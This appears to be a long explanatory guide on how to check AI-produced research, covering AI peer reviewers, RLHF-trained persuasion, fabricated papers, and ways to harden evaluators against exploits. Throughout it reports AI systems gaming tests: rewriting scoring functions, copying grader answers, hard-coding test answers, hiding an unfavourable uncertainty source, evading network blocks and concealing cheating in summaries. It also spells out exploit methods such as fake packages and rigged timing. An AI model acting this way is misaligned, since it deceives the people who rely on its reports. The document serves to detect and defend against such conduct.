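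To study the reasoning, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of transcripts (619, according to Science News) as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, and draw links between them. Evidence with no link to any later step counted as ignored. On 25 transcripts that people also labelled, the model agreed with them 95.7% of the time, slightly more than the people agreed with one another.

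| Pattern | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|
| The agent ignored a result it had gathered | 68% |
| It stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it | 53% |
| It never updated a belief | 71% |
| It revised a belief because evidence contradicted it | 26% |
| It tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

Suppose an agent adds chloride to an unknown solution and gets a white solid. Silver, lead and one form of mercury all produce one. Adding ammonia would distinguish them, because silver chloride dissolves, the mercury compound turns black and lead chloride does neither. If the agent reports silver without this test, its claim is untested, even if it happens to be right. If it adds the ammonia, sees the solid turn black and still reports silver, it has ignored evidence.

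Ríos-García and colleagues give 26% as a share of all transcripts, although Science News reports it as how often the agents successfully used contradictory evidence. An agent whose first hypothesis was correct may have had nothing to revise. Ignoring a result is also not always harmful. The rate of ignoring results was highest, at 82%, on the procedural tasks, where agents did best, and lowest, at 60%, on tasks that depended on testing hypotheses.

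Better instructions are unlikely to be enough on those harder tasks. The researchers gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run, but only a nearly complete solution improved their results. The choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, and the model's measured reasoning ability for 41.4%.

All three models date from 2025 or earlier, and later research suggests that part of the problem has eased. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested whether models update probabilities correctly when they receive new data. Models answering without reasoning broke Bayes' rule, but modern reasoning models calculated exact answers and stayed consistent over ten or more data points. An agent in a laboratory must also notice that a result bears on its hypothesis. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that planned its own work went from hypotheses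 to tests to evidence, and then to more tests, without ever stating a belief and revising it. The researchers addressed this with a protocol that ties every change of belief to a particular piece of evidence.

A reader who has only the transcript can do much the same by hand. For each conclusion, they can look for a test that could have contradicted it, then check what the agent did after seeing the result. If the agent ran no such test, the conclusion is a guess, no matter how much other data the agent collected.

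### A published criterion that tested the wrong property

A derivation can be algebraically sound and still answer a different question from the one asked. In November 2025 Steve Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, announced a paper in the peer-reviewed journal Physics Letters B, Hsu (2025), *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*. In a companion post, *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, he says the main idea came from GPT-5. He had one model instance generate each step and others check it, using GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen-Max.

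The paper is about whether quantum mechanics could be nonlinear without conflicting with relativity. In a nonlinear theory, unlike the standard one, the rule for how a system changes depends on the system's current state. Relativity allows many ways of slicing spacetime into successive moments, and predictions mustn't depend on the choice. GPT-5 proposed turning this requirement into an equation that any acceptable nonlinear theory would have to satisfy.

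Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London first objected that the paper was unnecessary. Oppenheim's blog post *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025) points out that Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had shown some 35 years earlier that nonlinear quantum mechanics allows faster-than-light signals. On closer reading, Oppenheim found a worse problem and described it in a short paper, *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). GPT-5's criterion tests whether a theory is local, meaning that the rule at each point uses only quantities at that point.

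Oppenheim showed this by applying the criterion to linear theories as well as nonlinear ones:

| | Local theory | Nonlocal theory |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Passes | Fails |
| Nonlinear | Passes | Fails |

The result changes between the columns but not between the rows, so the criterion can't detect nonlinearity. It also passes a theory it should reject. The local nonlinear theory in the table is a type Steven Weinberg proposed, and Gisin and Polchinski's argument applies to it. Suppose Alice and Bob share two particles whose spins are always opposite. Before any measurement, the average value of Bob's spin is 0. If Alice measures her particle's spin and finds it up, the average for Bob's becomes −1. In Weinberg's theory, Bob's particle evolves according to that average, so Alice's measurement would immediately change how his distant particle behaves.

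Hsu addressed the Weinberg case in the paper, accepting that the theory passes if operations at distant places give the same result in either order, but arguing that this property, called microcausality, breaks down as a nonlinear theory evolves. Lajos Diósi of the Wigner Research Center in Budapest argued in a comment on the paper (Diósi 2026) that microcausality survives and that Hsu's central claim is therefore false. A follow-up, *Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics*, works through the proof in more detail. Diósi and Oppenheim disagree on whether the Weinberg theory itself violates relativity or does so only once measurements are included, but both conclude that Hsu's argument fails to rule it out.

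Hsu replied in the comments under Oppenheim's post that the criterion rejects a more recent nonlinear model by Kaplan and Rajendran, which they designed to avoid faster-than-light signals. He suggested that the new conditions might be "more powerful than you think". This doesn't answer the objection about locality, because the Kaplan–Rajendran model is nonlocal in Oppenheim's sense, and Oppenheim's table already predicts that it would fail. Hsu also argued that the question deserves another look because physicists are still proposing nonlinear theories, which is a fair point. For example, Fedida and Kent (2026) propose a nonlinear theory of gravity in *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* and argue that it doesn't allow faster-than-light signals.

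The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri takes a middle position in *AI's First Physics Paper*. Kajuri considers the idea neat and thinks a test for hidden nonlocality could still be useful, but adds that Torre and Varadarajan showed in the 1990s that the starting equation in Hsu's paper is not well defined in more than two dimensions. Hsu answered that their result concerns evolution over long stretches and does not affect the small-scale conditions, but Varadarajan disputed this when Kajuri asked.

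Oppenheim asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review the paper, and none of them noticed that its criterion was wrong. GPT-5.1 did notice that the paper added nothing new. Once Oppenheim explained the flaw, GPT-5.1 agreed that the challenge was "exactly the right one". This agreement is weak evidence that the objection is right, because a model that defers to the user might accept a false objection just as readily. Anyone who uses a model's reaction as evidence should also try an objection they know is wrong.

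The journal version made it harder for readers to know where to look for errors. Its acknowledgements mention AI mainly for checking results, formatting and exploring related work, as a commenter on Woit's *Theoretical Physics Slop* pointed out. Only the companion article explains that GPT-5 supplied the central idea. Hsu was open about the risks, though. The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea* quotes him calling AI a "brilliant but unreliable genius" whose mistakes even experts can miss.

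### Exploit or honest error

Claude's uncertainty band was probably an exploit. Schwartz had specified what the band should contain, and Claude removed the part that made it look bad without noting the change on the plot. This made the plot look better to the physicist evaluating it but didn't improve the calculation. The copied formula looks more like an honest error, because later checks could expose it and a student could have made the same mistake. Nothing in the accounts of the GPT-5 paper suggests an exploit either, since the model seems to have confused two related properties.

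The direction of the errors can also help distinguish honest mistakes from reward hacking. If ten independent mistakes were each equally likely to move a result toward or away from the expected answer, all ten would move it closer only about once in 1,000 times. Another clue is whether the system reported its changes. The transcript may also show that the system found a disagreement and then altered a parameter without looking for the cause.

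An AI's admission that it cheated is weaker evidence than the code it altered. Claude told Schwartz "I cheated" about code in which it had replaced a formula with a simpler one that passed a test automatically. But Schwartz also found that Claude gave in under pressure, so it might have confessed to an innocent mistake.

In many cases it will remain unclear whether a mistake was an honest error or an exploit, but the same checks work either way. Recombining the three variations exposes a missing one whether Claude forgot it or dropped it to please Schwartz. The cause does affect what to check next. The reader can follow the steps that depend on the mistake, and if it was an exploit, should also recheck every other place where the system knew what answer its supervisor hoped to see.

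## Decide how much weight to give reviewers

Few readers can run all of these checks themselves, so they rely partly on reviewers. A reviewer's approval is evidence that a result is sound only if the reviewer approves sound work more often than unsound work. If a reviewer approves 80% of sound results and 40% of unsound ones, an approval doubles the odds that a result is sound. A result with a 25% chance of being sound (odds of 1 to 3) then rises to 40% (2 to 3). If the reviewer approves 80% of both, an approval leaves the odds unchanged. AI systems can make a reviewer less useful by raising the share of unsound work that the reviewer approves.

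### Why training on approval can reward persuasion

Many AI models learn partly from human ratings, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A separate model learns to predict which answers the raters will like, and training rewards those answers. Raters can only reward what looks right to them. A simulated claw that OpenAI trained this way learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

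Let p be the share of answers that are correct, a the rate at which raters approve correct answers, and b the rate at which they approve wrong ones. Then

approval = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and raters approve 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Raters then approve 60% of all answers. If the model learns to answer 10 more questions in every 100 correctly, overall approval rises to 64%. If it learns nothing about the subject but makes its wrong answers convincing enough that raters approve 65% of them, overall approval rises to 72.5%.

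Harder tasks strengthen a model's incentive to persuade raters. If raters approve correct answers with probability a and wrong answers with probability b, correcting a wrong answer raises its chance of approval by a − b, which is small when raters struggle to tell the two apart. Making a wrong answer more persuasive also raises its chance of approval, and a model gives more wrong answers when the questions are hard.

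### How often people accepted wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) used two tasks with known answers to test whether ordinary training has this effect. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and could consult the passage. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

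The table shows how often evaluators accepted an answer that was wrong.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The evaluators had not become careless, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

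After training, the model's programs were harder to read and better at passing the simple tests that people tend to write. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of them, and its clearer layout made the mistake easy to find. On the reading task, the trained model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence.

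Wen and colleagues also trained models that were rewarded for actually being correct. Those models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the flawed reward probably caused most of the effect. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and the study did not test evaluators with more time or expertise. The figures are therefore a poor estimate of how often a specialist with a week to check would accept a wrong result. They are more relevant to a busy reviewer who skims the argument and tries a few examples.

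### AI reviewers and fabricated papers

Later experiments found similar weaknesses in AI reviewers. In *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 wrote machine-learning papers about experiments that never took place, and three other OpenAI models reviewed them. The researchers set the passing score so that the panel would accept real submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, at the conference's own rate of about 32%.

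The panel accepted 67% of the most successful type of fabricated paper and between 32% and 54% of the other types. With a slightly lower passing score, the highest acceptance rate was 82%. Many real submissions are weak, so a polished fake could deserve a higher score than them for presentation. But if a panel accepts fabricated papers at least as often as real ones, its acceptance is no evidence that an experiment happened.

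The reviewers often noticed problems and recommended acceptance anyway. One reviewer, o3, raised integrity concerns about 38% of the papers of the most successful type, then gave a third of those a passing score. In a further test, Jiang and colleagues told the reviewers to look for fabrication. The share of papers that drew at least one concern rose from 57% to 86%, but the acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44%. Anyone who uses an AI review should therefore read the comments and not rely on the score.

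The best of three models correctly classified about 67% of a set of papers, half of them real and half fabricated. It caught 82% of the fabricated papers but also flagged 45% of the real ones. If 5% of submissions were fabricated, only about 9% of its flags would be correct. The other two models did little or no better than guessing. All three date from 2025, and they were given only the papers and could not run code.

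### How much rewording changes a score

Rewording a paper's abstract can mislead an AI reviewer, even if nothing in the paper is fabricated. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, reworded only the abstracts of 80 rejected conference papers, half of them AI-written. An abstract made up about 3.5% of a paper's text. The average score from eight AI reviews rose by a statistically significant amount in about 38% of cases.

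Counting only the successes, ratings rose by an average of 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. If the other papers' ratings had stayed the same, the average gain across all papers with Gemini 3 Flash would have been about 0.5.

Luck may account for some of the successes. A paper counted as a success if any of three reworded versions worked, and three independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false success about 14% of the time, still far below 38%. The evidence is weaker for 20 papers from the journal Nature Communications, where the researchers tried one version of each. The success rate was 20% with Gemini but only 5% with GPT, about what chance alone would produce. Journal papers are longer, so the abstract makes up less of what the reviewer reads.

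Clear rejections were the easiest to change, with a success rate above 50%. Reviewers' soundness ratings rose more than their presentation ratings, even though the experiments were identical.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that automated rewriting raised papers' AI scores by an average of 0.45 points. In *Review Arcade* (2026), it raised the overall score of 36% of papers.

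Asking a second AI reviewer for a score may not help much. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between AI reviewers' scores but only 0.15 between AI and human scores. If the AI reviewers agreed with each other because they were accurate, they should also have agreed with human experts. *Review Arcade*, however, found that AI and human scores agree about as well as two humans' scores do, but warns in its conclusion that this may not last once authors start writing for AI reviewers.

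### AI reviewers find many errors but miss omissions

AI reviewers are more useful for finding specific errors than for scoring papers. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, so a second system can add a lot when the aim is to collect possible errors.

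All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. This gap is serious for anyone checking an AI agent's work, because agents often mislead by leaving something out. For example, Claude dropped the largest variation from Schwartz's error band without saying so.

Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and AI reviewers raise a lot of concerns. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), a GPT review of an ICLR paper covered 52% of the concerns human reviewers had collectively raised, compared with 27% for a human review. But the GPT reviews listed a median of 36 concerns and the human reviews 11, so a reader had to sort through more than three times as many concerns for about twice the coverage.

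Baumann and colleagues report a similar result from another conference, AAAI-26. In a large survey, participants preferred AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including detecting technical errors, but thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and contain technical errors of their own.

### AI reviewers misled by other AIs' write-ups

In these experiments, people arranged the deception. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, believes something similar happens in ordinary work. In Redwood's April 2026 essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he describes a tendency he calls apparent-success-seeking, in which a model prioritises making its work look successful over making it successful. This is one expert's experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult tasks that are hard to check, and he says his use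 of the models is unusual.

Greenblatt often has a second copy of the model review the first one's work. This helps, but he describes four recurring problems:

- When an agent commissions its own reviewer, it sometimes writes instructions that lead to a less critical review.
- Some write-ups convince the reviewer that the agent achieved something it did not. This has occasionally happened even when Greenblatt told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating involved.
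- The reviewer's opinion of a piece of work can have surprisingly little to do with the progress made, partly because runs that cheat achieve less but look better.
- Reviewers are much more likely to miss cheating if nobody has told them to look for it and what kind to expect.

In one case, Greenblatt had several agents try to raise a score by different methods and asked another model to combine their work. One method was blatant cheating. The model's summary contained enough detail for a careful reader to notice the cheating but did not point it out, and Greenblatt spent time merging and tuning a worthless method. When he asked about cheating, the model identified it immediately.

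Greenblatt guesses that the cause is training that rewards work for looking good to a grader, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. He thought there was a 70% chance that the problems he saw would greatly diminish within a year on comparable tasks, but he expected similar problems to persist where even human experts often disagree about the answer. His experience is a good reason for the reader, rather than the agent, to choose the reviewer and write its instructions. The reviewer should also see the code and raw results before reading the agent's account of them.

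### What acceptance of an AI-written paper shows

In 2025 Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist to a workshop at ICLR. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. Nature later published the researchers' account of the system and the experiment, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), but it did not accept a paper written by the system.

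The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. At that rate, at least one of three ordinary submissions would get in 97% of the time. The result therefore shows that the system could write a paper of ordinary workshop quality, which no fully automated system had done before. The team judged none of its three papers good enough for the main conference.

People also did some of the selecting. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system produced about 40 ideas. The team picked three, ran each several times and submitted the best manuscript for each. They didn't edit the text, code or results, and they say they wanted to find out whether the system could produce one acceptable paper, not how often it would.

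The team inspected the accepted paper's code and found that the training and test sets overlapped by about 57%. This was a serious problem because the paper was about whether a training method helps networks handle new combinations of familiar parts. If 57% of test items also appear in the training data, a network that memorises those and solves only half of the others will score 78.5%. Yamada and colleagues' summary of the reviewers' comments doesn't mention the overlap. One reviewer who recommended acceptance chose a confidence rating meaning they had quite likely not understood central parts of the paper.

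An acceptance like this means that people in the field found the question interesting and the results plausible, but they may not have run the code or checked where the data came from. Journal peer review can have the same gap. For example, Physics Letters B published the paper whose GPT-5 criterion tested for the wrong property.

Sakana also built an AI reviewer, and Sakana AI says that it "matches human performance". That is true of its balanced accuracy, which averages its success on accepted and rejected papers. It scored 66–69% and human reviewers scored 66%, but they made different kinds of mistake:

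| | Approved papers that the conference rejected | Rejected papers that the conference accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Sakana's AI reviewer | 45–52% | 17% |
| Human reviewers | 17% | 52% |

An approval from the AI reviewer multiplies the odds that a paper is good by 1.6 to 1.8, while a human approval multiplies them by 2.8. If a paper has a 25% chance of being good, the AI's approval raises that to between 35% and 38%, and a person's raises it to 48%. The comparison is rough, because "good" only means that a conference accepted the paper, and the human figures come from a different conference. But the first column, where the human reviewers did much better, matters more to a reader who wants to avoid believing false claims.

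Some journals now screen papers before peer review. *記者用AI產出兩篇科學稿，IEEE期刊預檢發現引用問題* (林, 2026) describes a test that reporter Benjamin Skuse arranged with IEEE Access, using two AI-made optics papers. The first described a study that never took place, and a screening tool flagged 12 invented references. The second came from a system that had run computational experiments, and its references were real. The editor spotted meaningless labels in its figures that the tools had missed, and said the journal would have rejected it for citing too many papers that had not been peer reviewed. Neither paper reached a peer reviewer, so the test shows only that checking references catches careless fabrication.

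### When specialists do find the fault

Specialists found the faults in several of the most prominent false claims. An outside user showed that Sakana's claimed GPU speedups were false, Schwartz discovered that Claude had faked plots, and Oppenheim found the flaw in the GPT-5 criterion.

These people had relevant knowledge and no three-minute limit. Each made a specific comparison that could have found no fault, such as running the GPU programs in a different order. However, these cases are well known because someone found the fault, so they can't show how often specialists miss one.

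A reader should find out what each reviewer did. Approval from three experts is weak support if they only read the paper and found it plausible, but much stronger if one rederived the main formula and another reran the experiment on new data. Reviewers should also be able to say what result would have led them to reject the claim.

Questioning the authors can also help. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026) describes a submission to the machine-learning journal TMLR whose authors could not answer an editor's basic questions about it. Authors who can't explain their claims are unlikely to have checked them, though good answers wouldn't prove the paper right.

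### Reviewers who rerun the work

In tests by Luo and colleagues, an AI auditor did no better than chance with the paper alone but became much more accurate with the logs and code. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also compares these two kinds of review and concludes that the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system that reads only the manuscript, "cannot be trusted in isolation".

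ScientistTwo, a research agent from Google, has had both kinds. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon et al., 2026) reports that the agent beat the best human result on 86 of 107 research problems. Two AI reviewers, one of them the Stanford system, gave its papers higher average ratings than accepted conference papers. These ratings are weak evidence for the reasons above. The developers' audit is more useful because they reran the code to confirm each reported number, looked for reward hacking, and compared the written methods with the programs. They also checked 1,814 references and found none that were invented. An audit by someone outside the company would be stronger evidence. Rerunning the code with the same evaluator would repeat any exploit the audit missed.

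A reviewer who runs the work can also be misled if their tests are predictable. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment could run every program, but the trained model had learned to pass simple tests like theirs. A reviewer needs tests that the system has not trained against, preferably difficult or unusual ones.

### Debate and checkable solutions

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that each model will expose the other's errors. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that only the debaters had read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor the debate. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. But in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, each model argued unopposed, and better arguments led people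 to accept more wrong answers.

The judges' main handicap was not having seen the text, which the debaters could quote. Each question had two possible answers, one of them correct. In a dispute over a new theory, both debaters may be wrong, or both may miss the same flaw, as the three models that checked Schwartz's calculation sometimes did. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had tested few of the methods for helping human evaluators, such as debate, on subtle errors that mislead people. Debate is a promising way to find objections, but a reader should still check the winning argument.

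Another remedy is to train models to write solutions that are easier to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 on primary-school mathematics problems, and found that training only for correct answers could make solutions harder to follow. They then trained a model to write correct solutions that a smaller model would accept, and an adversarial version to write wrong solutions that the smaller model would also accept. As training went on, people working under a time limit became better at judging the first model's solutions and worse at judging the adversarial model's. Clear writing therefore helps a reviewer when the model's training rewards correct answers, but it doesn't guarantee that the solution is honest.

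### Test the reviewer

AI can also help human reviewers write better reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) reports a randomised trial at ICLR in which 26.6% of the reviewers who received AI feedback revised their reviews. The feedback aimed to make reviews clearer and more useful to authors, so the revisions are not evidence that reviewers caught more false results.

Planted errors measure that more directly. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test with 45 altered copies and 15 clean copies of real papers in each of two fields, astrophysics and machine learning. The altered copies show how many errors a reviewer catches, and the clean copies show how many false alarms it raises. Both figures are needed because a reviewer that objects to everything will catch every error.

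A reader can run a small test of an AI reviewer before relying on it. They can take a few sound reports similar to the one in question, change a number in one, delete an unfavourable result from another and leave the rest unchanged, then give them all to the reviewer. If the reviewer misses the deleted result, its approval of the real report is little evidence that the report is complete.

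## Set up AI research so that exploits are rarer and easier to find

The people who plan a project can prevent many exploits that a reviewer would otherwise have to find. In Thaman's benchmark, a few changes to the agents' workspace cut the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents still completed almost as many tasks (82.8%, down from 83.2%).

### What to tell the agent

Instructions cost almost nothing, but a general request not to cheat has a poor record. In June 2025 METR gave OpenAI's o3 a task from RE-Bench with five versions of the prompt and ran each version 20 times. It counted the runs in which o3's first reply described a plan to exploit the evaluator. Rogero reprints the results:

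| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a planned exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The request for intended methods may not have made o3 exploit more often. If the true rate were 80% with every prompt, 20 runs would produce between 13 and 19 exploits about 95% of the time, and all five results are in that range. But none of the additions to the prompt came close to eliminating exploits.

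In a small replication from a one-week project, published by BlueDot, o3 reward hacked in ten out of ten runs, and clearer rules made no difference. Adding a threat, "Any attempt on cheating will result in disqualification", reduced this to three out of ten. The author called the effect brittle and could not explain it.

Telling models which exploits are forbidden also helps. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave models instructions such as not to hard-code the answers to tests, and exploit rates fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Rates fell almost to zero on a task where the model could meet a sales quota by recording invalid sales, but fell much less on programming tasks. The benefit is probably smaller on a new problem, because people can't name exploits they haven't thought of.

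An agent also needs permission to leave a task unsolved. In one task, the file that should have described the work was empty, and many models made up an answer. When the prompt told them to skip anything they couldn't solve, the rate of made-up answers fell to 7% for Grok and below 3% for every other model. A similar option worked less well on programming problems with a faulty test.

Most of those models date from 2025. For newer ones, *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives exploit rates on impossible tasks with and without a prompt against hacking:

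| Model | Task | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Programming | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Programming | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Using a graphical interface | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a graphical interface | 24.0% | 31.6% |

The newer model followed the instruction more often, but it still cheated on a fifth of the programming tasks. A planner should therefore write down which methods are forbidden and how to report failure, then enforce as many of the rules as possible in software. One METR task allowed only a small set of programming operations, but the scoring program was bad at detecting others. Many runs used forbidden operations and often got very high scores. METR could not tell whether the models had cheated or had forgotten the rule, but software that rejected the forbidden operations would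 have stopped them in either case.

### Keep the answers and the scoring program out of reach

The agent should not be able to open any file that contains the test answers. In one of Thaman's tasks, the agent had to find certain entries in a large log, which takes about eight tool calls. In one run, o3 listed the files, found an index that the grader used, and copied the answers from it in two calls. When Thaman removed the folder containing the index from the workspace, o3 solved the task honestly.

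Thaman combined four changes. Limiting which files the agent could read cut exploits by 36.9% when used alone, and protecting the evaluator by locking its files and rejecting any submission in the wrong format cut them by 41.5%. The other two changes were randomising intermediate results and verifying each step. All four together cut exploits by 87.7%. These figures include only exploits that Thaman's detection rules could recognise, so a new kind might be missing from the counts both with and without the changes.

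Internet access makes test answers harder to protect. NIST reports that Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers, and that blocking the site that hosted many of them lowered scores by about 15%. Blocking one route may not be enough, though. According to Rogero, when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain GitHub commands, its agents tried others to get around the block. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. Where possible, a project should give agents offline copies of the papers and software they need. If agents must have internet access, the final test data should be new and unpublished.

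A program that the agent didn't write should compute the score, somewhere the agent's code cannot alter it. METR saw o3 redefine what "equal" meant in PyTorch so that any answer matched the correct one. In another run, o3 replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success. Both tricks worked because the submission ran alongside the scoring code. Thaman's grader ran outside the agent's workspace, read only the output folder, and recomputed the answers using hidden data.

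### Attack the evaluator before using it

Even a well-protected evaluator may accept work that doesn't solve the task, so it is worth having an AI system try to fool it. In June 2026 Zhong and colleagues published a method for this, the hacker–fixer loop. They first audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which agents use a computer's command line. They told three leading models to pass each task without solving it, and did not let them see the checking code. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. This figure measures how many tasks an agent can exploit when it tries to, rather than how often agents cheat in normal use.

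Many tasks had several flaws. One required a virtual display with three screen sizes. Some agents installed empty packages with the right names, others started a dummy process that looked like the display software, and others replaced the program that lists screen sizes with a script that printed the expected text. Repairing one of these flaws would have left the other two, which is why the method works in rounds:

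1. A "hacker" model gets up to three attempts to pass the task without solving it.
2. If it succeeds, a "fixer" model changes the evaluator to block that exploit.
3. A "solver" model tries to do the task honestly. If it fails, the loop discards the change and gives the fixer a record of the failure.

The loop repeats until the hacker fails or the budget runs out. Zhong and colleagues let the hacker read the evaluator's code, and shared repairs between tasks that use the same scoring software. Reading the code helped the hacker find subtler exploits. KernelBench calculates speedup by dividing the reference program's time by the new kernel's time. One hacker made the reference program do pointless work and got a speedup of 93,862 times. A stronger model without access to the code didn't find that exploit in 49 attempts.

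The researchers built the repairs with Gemini 3 Flash and tested them against the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. "Known exploits" are attacks in which the model received a description of a published trick.

| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench: known exploits that worked | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench: other attacks that worked | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench: honest attempts that passed | 98% | 98% |
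| Terminal Bench: known exploits that worked | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench: other attacks that worked | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench: honest attempts that passed | 76% | 65% |

The KernelBench result needed an extra correction. To save money, the researchers had replaced the solver with a single reference solution, which never used PyTorch's standard function for loading custom kernels. So nobody noticed when the fixer blocked that function, and the final evaluator rejected every honest kernel. The 98% comes from a version in which the fixer had relaxed the overly strict rules. Anyone repairing an evaluator should test it on several honest solutions that work in different ways.

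Terminal Bench was harder because its tasks have less in common, and most of the known exploits still worked. Better tests can't fix some of its tasks. One requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but inside the benchmark's container an ordinary deletion leaves the same visible result. The evaluator would need access to the underlying disk to tell the difference.

The fall in honest passes matters too, because a test that rejects correct answers may encourage cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents 154 difficult programming problems. Nine had faulty tests, some of which accepted only one of several correct answers. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, hard-coded test answers on four of those nine problems but on only one of the other 145.

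### Why a limit on submissions is weak protection

Limiting scored submissions reduces lucky results and makes it slower to work out test labels from the scores. It does little about a flaw in the evaluator, because an exploit may need only one submission. Before the repairs to Terminal Bench, a single attack without hints worked 39% of the time, and at least one of three attempts worked on 56% of tasks. Cutting the limit from three submissions to one would therefore not have prevented most of the successful exploits.

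After the repairs, the success rate of a single attack fell to 17%, and the share of tasks where at least one of three attacks succeeded fell to 30%.

A single submission can also reveal a lot about hidden tests. Rogero reports that GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions that exposed a task's hidden tests. A project that runs submitted code next to secret tests should stop that code from reading the tests or sending back anything except its answers. It should also hold back a second set of tests until the end.

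### Keep full logs

Thaman's system recorded every command and every file that the agent read or changed, then searched these records for exploits using fixed rules. To test the rules, Thaman read 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones. Three of the flags were wrong, and none of the unflagged runs contained an exploit. A sample of 50 is too small to rule out exploits in a few percent of unflagged runs.

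An agent's visible reasoning can help reveal exploits, but not all of them. Among models that showed their reasoning, 72% of runs with an exploit included an explicit justification, often that the shortcut was more efficient. Someone who read only the reasoning could have missed the other 28%.

Complete records also allow a second search when the first one fails. Anthropic searched its transcripts for cases in which models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests, but it missed one set of transcripts. The company found that set in August 2026 while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, and Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. If the company had kept only summaries, it might never have found the incident.

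### Compare ways of detecting exploits

Gabor and colleagues tested three detection methods on the same programs. They hid up to 30% of each problem's tests from the agents, checked whether the agents had changed the test files, and had AI judges read the problem and the final code. People then reviewed the flagged cases. The table covers Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, but its last row excludes Gemini CLI.

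| Method | What it found | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | 14 programs passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven were reward hacking and three were partial solutions. | The other four were honest programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three partial solutions passed every test. |
| Changes to test files | Gemini edited or deleted test files in a few runs. | Its programs were correct in all of them. |
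| GPT-5 as judge | It found most of about a dozen cases in 308 programs. | It missed two and raised three false alarms. |

Hidden tests take few resources to run, and text that an agent writes to influence an AI judge can't affect their results. They are a good first filter for hard-coded answers, but they miss partial solutions that happen to pass every test case. They also miss failed attempts to cheat, such as programs that hard-code the answers to a few tests but still fail others.

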